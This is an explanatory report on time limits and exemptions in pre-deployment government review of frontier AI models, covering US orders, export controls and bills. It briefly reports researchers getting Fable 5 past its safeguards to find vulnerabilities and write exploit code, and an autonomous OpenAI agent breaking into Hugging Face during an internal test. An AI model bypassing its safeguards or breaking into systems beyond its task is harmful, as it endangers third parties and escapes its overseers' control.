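# Time limits on pre-deployment safety review of AI systems, and exemptions for high-stakes systems

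## What is a time limit on safety review, and what is an exemption from it?

Pre-deployment review means examining an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it or puts it to use. Reviewers check, for example, whether the model can help a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards against such misuse hold up under attack. A time limit on this review sets a maximum or minimum length for some part of the process. Drug regulators, competition authorities and permit offices have worked under such limits for decades. They are recent for AI, and the people who propose, report and criticise them often use the same words for different rules.

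A developer tests its own model first. It has complete access, but it also wants to sell the model, which is the usual argument for adding an outside evaluator, either a private one or a government institute. The U.S. institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks and still lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so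 that evaluators can measure the model's underlying capabilities.

Because these agreements are voluntary, a bad finding leads first to changes that the developer chooses to make. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a closed list of outcomes, each with written reasons. The developer could proceed, proceed with conditions, release the model to a limited group, wait a bounded time for more evidence, or face a restriction under a named legal power. A bounded wait is itself a time limit, so a review can end by setting a new one.

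### Whom the limit binds

A review cap is the longest time a reviewer may take before the applicant may proceed or some other consequence follows. A waiting period is the shortest time a developer must wait before releasing or using a model, whatever the review finds.

Suppose evaluators clear a model on day 12. The developer may release it that day under a 30-day review cap, but must hold it until day 30 under a 30-day waiting period. If the evaluators are instead still undecided on day 30, the rule that sets the cap must specify whether the developer may release the model. Under the waiting period, the developer may release it without a verdict unless another rule prevents it.

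*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, makes the best-known proposal for a waiting period in AI. It calls for legal "speed limits" on using AI to build its own successors. The first wait would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During the wait, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. The wait applies to use inside the company, so it could cover a model that is never released to the public.

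Order expiry is the date on which a government's restriction on a model lapses unless the government renews it. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the US Commerce Department imposed such a restriction on 12 June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and so ended public access to them. A restriction can stay in force after the reason for it has gone if nobody has to review it. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill from July 2026, would require such a review. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary judgement that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but that provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary also could not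 let a provisional order lapse and then issue another on the same facts.

These limits are easy to misread. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is Executive Order 14409, provides for voluntary government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release them to other trusted partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) described this as access 30 days before public release, which mistakes a maximum for a fixed period and the partner release for the public one. The public release typically comes after the partner phase, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

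### Four choices in the design of a limit

Whoever writes a time limit has to decide when the clock starts, what stops it, who can extend the limit and what happens when it expires. Article 13 of the European Union's Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), is a compact example. It governs the permits a business may need before offering a service in an EU country.

Under the directive, the period starts only once the applicant has submitted all the documents. A reviewer of AI models could count from the developer's first notice, from the day evaluators can log in to the model, or from the day they have the version without safeguards that they need. If the period starts with the notice, a developer that is slow to hand over materials leaves the reviewer less time. If it starts with a complete file, the reviewer can delay the start by finding the file incomplete.

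Stopping the clock means suspending the count of days, most often while the reviewer waits for information. The European Medicines Agency's *Clock stop* limits the term to the time in which an applicant prepares answers to the regulator's questions. According to the agency's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the first evaluation of a drug lasts up to 120 days. The count then pauses, and the company generally has up to three months to reply. A later milestone, on day 180 of the procedure, therefore arrives about 270 days after the start if the first evaluation takes the full 120 days and the company takes the full three months.

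An extension is extra time in a single case, usually on stated grounds. A deadline does not really bind a reviewer that can extend it as often as it likes. The Services Directive allows the authority only one extension, for a limited time, when the complexity of the matter justifies it. The authority must give its reasons and tell the applicant before the original period ends. Another rule might leave the decision to a higher official or a court, or require the applicant's consent.

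There are two possible rules for what happens if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. Under default release, the applicant may proceed. Lawyers call this tacit or deemed approval, and it is the ordinary rule under the directive. Under default hold, the applicant may not proceed until the reviewer decides. ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a positive model of official silence, in which an unanswered claim counts as granted, from a negative model, in which it counts as refused. It notes that most legal systems have both. A deemed refusal differs from a default hold because it closes the case, while a hold leaves it open.

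Legislators can also penalize lateness in other ways. Under a permitting act that Congress passed on 1 December 2026, applicants for certain energy projects can sue if a permit is unreasonably delayed by more than 60 days and the delay is part of a pattern of unequal treatment. The National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* sets out these narrow conditions.

The American window for frontier models leaves most of this open. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no response times for the government. De Mooy finds that it also doesn't define when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out, and argues for a maximum period with default release. To hold the model back after that, the government would have to invoke a defined legal power and state its basis. A thirty-day window is a strict limit if it ends in default release and the clock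 can't be stopped, but it is closer to a target if it ends in default hold and the clock can be stopped freely.

### Four ways to give a reviewer more time

An exemption removes the time limit for a class of cases. A longer tier gives a class of harder or more serious cases a longer but still fixed limit. The legislator sets the terms of both in advance for a whole class, whereas an extension or a stopped clock depends on what happens in a particular review.

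Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, is reviewed under a 30-day cap with default release. Its developer submits a complete file on 1 March, so the cap runs out on 31 March. On 21 March, the evaluators see Heron complete part of an attack on a simulated power grid. They want to test whether it would get further with better tools, but that will take weeks. Unless the rule provides for this case, they have ten days left to object, attach conditions or clear the model on the evidence they have. If they do nothing, the developer may release Heron when the cap runs out.

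If the rule permits an extension, the reviewer can write to the developer before 31 March, explain what the evaluators saw and take 15 more days. The deadline then moves to 15 April, which is final if the rule follows the European pattern of allowing only one extension.

The reviewer might instead stop the clock. On 21 March, with 20 days counted, it asks for the records of Heron's training on security tasks, and the count pauses. The developer needs 25 days to put the records together. The count resumes on 15 April with ten days left and ends on 25 April. The review has officially taken 30 days, although 55 have passed since the developer filed. The total time depends partly on how quickly the developer responds, and the count stays paused if the developer never does.

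A longer tier might give the reviewer 90 days for any model above a certain level of hacking ability. The evaluators learned only on 21 March that Heron belongs in this tier, so the rule has to specify whether the 90 days count from the filing on 1 March, which would make the last day 30 May, or from the discovery, which would make it 19 June.

If models of Heron's kind are exempt, 31 March has no legal effect. The evaluators may finish in April or the following year, and the developer never gains permission to release the model just because they haven't responded. The developer can't plan around a date or complain that the evaluators missed a deadline. This assumes that some rule bars release until the review ends. In a purely voluntary scheme, a developer whose review has no end date can in principle abandon it and release the model.

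One provision of the Services Directive lets states remove automatic approval after a missed deadline where "overriding reasons relating to the public interest" justify it. This resembles an exemption from the time limit but isn't one, because the authority must still answer within the fixed period. On 1 April, Heron's reviewer would be visibly late, but Heron would stay unreleased.

A sentence such as "high-stakes systems are exempt" can describe a stricter regime or a looser one, depending on which limit the exemption is from. An exemption from a review cap lets the reviewer take longer, while an exemption from a waiting period lets the developer proceed sooner. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, the developer could begin safety work with a new model at once.

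### The dilemma

Safety reviews have deadlines because they tend to drag on without them. An official who clears a dangerous model can expect blame, while another month's delay hurts the developer and users who may never learn what they went without. A fixed date forces a decision and leaves less room for favouritism and pressure. De Mooy counts bounded timelines among the features that distinguish a governance process from mere discretion.

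A time limit sets the same deadline for easy and hard models. A small update to a familiar model may need only a few days of testing, while a model with a new and dangerous ability needs far more, and an error about it does more harm. The law firm Haug Partners says the American review window may be too long for a competitive market and too short for adequate testing. If the law exempts models with dangerous abilities, the limit may apply only to reviews that would have ended early anyway, and the most consequential reviews can continue indefinitely. If the law doesn't exempt them, the reviewer has to decide while evidence on the worst risks is still limited. Legislators faced a similar problem when they set deadlines for criminal trials and then had to allow more time for complex cases.

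It is also hard to tell in advance which AI systems are exempt. A high-stakes system is one whose failure or misuse could cause severe harm, but each rule defines this differently. The FRONTIER Act's "catastrophic risk" starts at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under the White House order, a "covered frontier model" is one that the Director of the National Security Agency determines has crossed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Often the review itself is meant to find out whether a model crosses such a threshold, so the reviewer may learn only halfway through whether its deadline applies. A reviewer that wants more time also has a motive to find that the model is exempt.

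A threshold based on computing power avoids the circularity, because a developer knows before training how much it will use. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. De Mooy objects that computing power is only a screen, because developers can stay just under the threshold, and cheap additional training can later change what a model can do without crossing it.

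## How has the US 30-day review window worked so far?

Executive Order 14409 ties its review window to a model's hacking ability, rather than to computing power, because of one model, Anthropic's Mythos. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to Project Glasswing, a consortium of companies, for defensive work. That spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an order whose early draft would have made review mandatory.

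### From 90 days to 30

By May the draft scheme was voluntary and would give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some of the companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had still indicated that they favoured the scheme.

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to the signing of an AI executive order on Thursday 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on planes. Trump told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Who else intervened is less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's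 AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both said those conversations came after the decision, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the fullest account of that month's arguments. Both wanted Trump to sign, and Frazier had earlier helped to propose a similar testing period, but they take seriously the disadvantage that a company that joins a voluntary scheme ships later than a rival that stays out. They also doubt whether CAISI has the staff and money for the work, and cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month span with six model releases. If all six had qualified and each review had taken the full 90 days, evaluators would have been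 reviewing about six models at any time. A 30-day window would have cut that to about two, and a 14-day window to about one.

Ninety days is also longer than some product cycles. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026. GPT-6 Sol followed 75 days later, on 22 September according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came 84 days apart. If every model waited 90 days, releases would keep the same spacing, but the public would always be about a generation behind the companies' internal models. A foreign competitor outside the scheme would not have to wait.

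Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this drawback was worth accepting because early access lets the government and selected companies patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. They also argued that abandoning the order would not keep officials out of release decisions. Officials would still intervene, but privately, on terms set case by case, and in a hurry once something went wrong. Seventeen days after the article appeared, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models with immediate effect.

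By then Trump had signed a revised order, on 2 June. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, it is nearly identical to the May draft except that 90 days became 30. It was close to what the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had reportedly wanted. Sacks had pressed for a lighter approach, and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, for tighter restrictions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Press accounts treat 90 and 14 days as bargaining positions, and none connects either number, or the final 30 days, to an estimate of how long the tests take.

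### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process. It works in this order:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
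3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Only step 3 has a time limit. The White House set none for the NSA's decision or the partner phase. A model could wait 20 days for a designation, spend 30 days with the government and another 40 with partners, and reach the public after 90 days, the period Trump refused to sign in May, without anyone breaking the limit.

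The 30 days are also a period of access to the model, and the order does not require a verdict at the end of it. On paper, the developer may release the model whenever it likes, because under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for release. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that officials kept waiting until day 50 could not use the order to make them finish.

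The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of the opposite risk, that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the danger. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who pays for the new work.

### The export controls on Anthropic

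The first time the government acted against a specific model after the signing, it used a different power, export controls. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted Glasswing partners. On 12 June, it received an export-control directive requiring it to block foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic said that day that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all access to both versions.

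The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique. It blocks more than 99% of attempts but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

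Selected US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days, up to the lifting of the controls. De Mooy counts 19, which fits the date Fable 5 returned.

Eighteen days is quick for building a fix, testing it and persuading a government to accept it, but everyone involved knew which technique they had to block, and customers were waiting. Evaluators in a pre-release review have to look for faults nobody has reported yet, so the episode is weak evidence about how long such a review takes. It did show that the government could stop a model without using the order's 30-day process. De Mooy notes that customers who depended on the models had no published criteria for the shutdown and no defined path to reinstatement.

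### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group of partners instead, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got access. OpenAI's announcement describes them as partners whose participation it had "shared with the government", but Altman told his staff that officials were "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

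CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) describes the model as the first American frontier model cleared through a federal review. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 8 July, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing rest entirely with the companies.

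The public saw a 13-day delay, but the review lasted longer. On the day of the preview, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for the past month. That puts the start in late May, before Trump had signed the order. The partner release came about 30 days later, close to the order's limit, and the public release came about six weeks after the start. The start date is uncertain because OpenAI writes that it previewed its plans and the models' capabilities, which could mean briefings rather than access for evaluators. If CAISI got the model only in mid-June, the testing was much shorter than either period.

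A six-week review could delay the launch by 13 days because much of it overlapped with OpenAI's own preparations, which included several weeks of attacking and strengthening its safeguards. The burden of a time limit on a developer is the number of days it delays the launch, and a review that begins early enough may not delay it at all.

OpenAI still objected publicly, saying this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. It cooperated because it thought that was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

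It is disputed whether OpenAI could have refused. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic, two weeks earlier, were an implicit threat to every later model, though he accepts that they may have been legitimate. He infers this from the sequence of events and OpenAI's evident reluctance, and cites no explicit threat against the company. Even without one, the commercial risk would push a cautious developer to wait. The order leaves it free to release on day 31, but officials who are still worried then can restrict the model afterwards, as they did with Fable 5.

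### The framework of August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got a preview the next day. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on such meetings.

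By those accounts, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) in August that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The order, by contrast, promised a measured threshold of cyber capability. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still listed the definition among the unanswered questions, along with how a company engages the government and who reviews the model. One source said officials expect a company to know when it is making a frontier model.

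Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fall outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release, and that some experts think the exclusion could help Chinese developers, who make many of the best ones. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone, but no developer can recall a model that people have already copied, so review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

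Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This lets evaluators test something close to what users will get, but it also removes most of the overlap that kept the delay to GPT-5.6 short. If a model is ready to sell on the day the government receives it, a 30-day review delays the launch by 30 days.

### GPT-6 Astra and the order of US and UK testing

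OpenAI submitted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and in early September Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The company released the model, but neither it nor the government has published when the review began, how long it took or whether officials asked for changes. Participants don't have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place.

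Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also examined Astra before its public release. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, it gave US bodies access for testing but not the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had the model when it was released. ITPro reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

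Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. According to ITPro's summary of a Politico report, the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the British until US authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. A senior US official defended the practice to Politico by saying "they're American companies", and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model. Astra's launch is consistent with that claim only if the Americans tested the model first and left the British enough time before the launch. According to the Financial Times, UK officials saw the decision on Mythos 5.1 as part of a wider protectionist turn among US technology companies.

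In May, when the draft still allowed 90 days, an industry source raised this problem with Axios, asking whether a company that had given its model to the US government would be free to share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. A 30-day window shortens the wait but does not settle this. If the US and British institutes test at the same time, the British review need not add any days. If the British institute has to wait for the US one, and the company hands over a model that is nearly ready to launch, either the company delays the launch or the British institute tests the model after its public release.

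### What the record shows about speed

| Models | Start of government review or restriction | Outcome | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June, after release | Controls lifted 30 June, Fable 5 restored 1 July | 18 days of controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Late May for first previews; start of testing not public | Partner release 26 June, public release 9 July | About 30 days, then 13 |
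| Mythos 5.1 | Not public | Release to approved partners 1 September | Not public |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public | Public release | Not public |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Not public | Launch 22 September | Not public |

The government acted quickly in the two cases with known dates, but neither case tests the 30-day window. The agencies had not finished the framework when GPT-5.6 came out, and the government imposed the controls on Anthropic under a different power. In both cases the restriction ended when officials were satisfied, and no account mentions a deadline that forced them to decide. The companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry and made staff available to the government. The administration also did not want people to think it was licensing models. Those pressures could explain the pace without any time limit.

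The public cannot tell whether the government kept within 30 days for the later models, because nobody has published the rules for starting, extending or ending that period. For GPT-5.6, the choice of start date alone could change the calculated length of the review by weeks. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers and the sharing of models with foreign governments among the issues not yet settled in public.

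The quality of the reviews is just as hard to judge. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed. A short review might mean that evaluators worked efficiently or missed something, and without their findings, outsiders can't tell which. De Mooy suggests that the government publish each year how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and its outcome, and keep a public log of extensions for cases in which officials fail to report. Publishing this information wouldn't reveal how the classified tests work.

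## What other time limits have been proposed or enacted for AI?

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model but does not settle what happens if evaluators are still unsure at the end. But under OpenAI's blueprint for federal law and a House bill from November, a developer could release its model if the government ran out of time. Other bills would let officials stop a model in an emergency, and one would limit how long such an order lasts. The head of Anthropic wants a minimum wait before a new model helps build the next one. All the bills were still in committee in late November.

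### OpenAI's deadline for the evaluators

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI testing of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and would recommend changes. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

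CAISI would have to finish its review within "a defined statutory timeline", but OpenAI suggests no number of days, so Congress would have to choose the length. If CAISI missed the date "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy the model without penalty. This is a review cap with default release. OpenAI doesn't mention extensions or a longer limit for more dangerous models. It also doesn't address what happens if a developer hands over its model late. "Other constraints" is broad enough to cover that case, so a statute would have to specify when the time limit starts to run.

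OpenAI wants the duty to begin only after CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but gives no test for deciding when it does. Later versions of a model would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds. This would limit the number of reviews, but it would also give developers a reason to release improvements in steps small enough to stay under the thresholds.

Since CAISI could not block a model, the government would not lose a veto if CAISI missed its deadline. The public would lose information, because the developer would have no findings to publish if CAISI never finished. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to keep frontier systems off government computers unless they have been through a recognized safety evaluation. A model released because CAISI was late could be available to everyone except the government, unless another recognized evaluator had tested it. That is hard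 to reconcile with the promise of release without penalty, and a company with large government contracts might prefer to wait for CAISI to finish.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI has too few people to keep up, models are released without an evaluation, so the rule is weakest when the evaluators are busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan doesn't think computing power is the main problem, since testing a model takes far less of it than training one. The harder costs are specialists who could earn more in industry and classified computing facilities.

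The objection matters most for catastrophic risks. If a developer ignored CAISI's findings and a lesser harm followed, its reputation would suffer and it might have to pay damages, but neither consequence would undo a biological attack. Khan grants that OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, and suggests either giving CAISI enough funding to meet its deadlines or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

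An extension would help CAISI handle a temporary rush but not a lasting staff shortage. Suppose six models arrive in 90 days, the three-month total Neil Chilson cited in May, and CAISI can review only four. The other two would take another 45 days. A 30-day extension would allow CAISI to finish one of them, but more models would have arrived by then. Without more staff, CAISI would have to extend again or leave some models unreviewed.

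### A mandatory review by the NSA

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. Khan calls this a sharply different answer. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that combines a power to hold models back with OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines.

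MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could go ahead if the government didn't finish the review in time.

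For the hypothetical model Heron, filed on 1 March, the first period would end on 31 March and the extension on 30 April. Evaluators who saw the attack on the power grid on 21 March would have 40 days to investigate it instead of 10. If they were still undecided on 30 April, Heron could go on sale.

Missing the deadline would have much more serious consequences here than under OpenAI's plan. The NSA could keep a model off the market until the developer made the recommended changes, but only if it responded in time. Khan's point about capacity matters more here, because a shortage of evaluators would leave the government unable to hold back a dangerous model. The rule would also give the NSA a motive to send a cautious list of recommendations on day 59, whether or not its tests were complete. CAISI would have no such motive under the blueprint, since its recommendations would not be binding.

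Gottheimer argues that review should be mandatory because voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. He accepts that private testers can help developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to stand in for the government. These are reasons to give the work to the NSA, but they don't show whether the agency can do it in 60 days.

### Emergency orders that lapse

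The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on review time, because developers would not need the government's approval before release. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed private assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections after a regular assessment report, and seven days after a supplemental report prompted by new information. In either case, the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the corrections were adequate. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

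The Secretary could then issue an emergency order against the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out how a provisional order leads to a final one.

A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. Courts cannot review the order at this stage, except on constitutional grounds. The developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes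 first. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the order lapses by day 38. If it asks on day 10 and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

Missing those dates would end the case. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force and no hearing request is pending. If a request is still pending on day 45, the restriction lapses, and the Secretary needs materially different facts to impose another. The bill therefore applies default release to the models that most alarm the government. The risk is limited because the Secretary controls the hearing and can avoid a lapse by deciding on time. It would be greatest when officials suspect a severe danger but cannot yet show adequate evidence of it.

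The final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. A model could stay restricted for up to 135 days after the provisional order on the first finding alone, and for years with further findings. A developer can apply to end the order early, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Section 8 sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so in this one case a late answer keeps the model off the market.

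The bill probably would not have changed the export controls on Anthropic in June. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8, and such restrictions imposed by another route would be unenforceable. But the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, and a bypass that exposed a few software vulnerabilities may fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials citing a lesser danger could still use export controls, without the 45-day expiry.

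Some supporters think the threshold comes too late for safety as well. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. If Congress added them, it would have to decide whether they should expire too.

The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined AI bill that could go to a floor vote in December. By late November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident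 reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI helps build new models. Trahan released a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a change to the 45-day and 90-day rules. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets in January, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

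A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports a penalty of $20 million a day for defying an order but doesn't mention when an order would expire. If the bill sets no expiry date, a company would have to persuade officials to lift the restriction, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials have to justify keeping it.

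The Kill Switch Act would also do little before a system's release. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so it might not have counted as an incident under the bill.

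### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei is concerned about a danger that can arise before a model reaches any customer. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and a better model can speed up that work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help. The wait of 60 to 90 days is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

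Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said the company may lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

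How much a wait slows development depends on the time between models. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days apart. If Anthropic started each model when it finished the last, a 14-day wait would leave 70 days for the finished model to help develop the next one. A 60-day wait would leave 24 days. With a 90-day wait, the next model would be finished before the previous one could be used, so each model could help only with the one after next. The real effect would be smaller, because companies work on several generations at once and Amodei's proposed law would cover only much more capable models, which arrive less often than updates. Even so, a 90-day wait could lengthen the whole development cycle, while a 14-day wait looks like a brief interruption.

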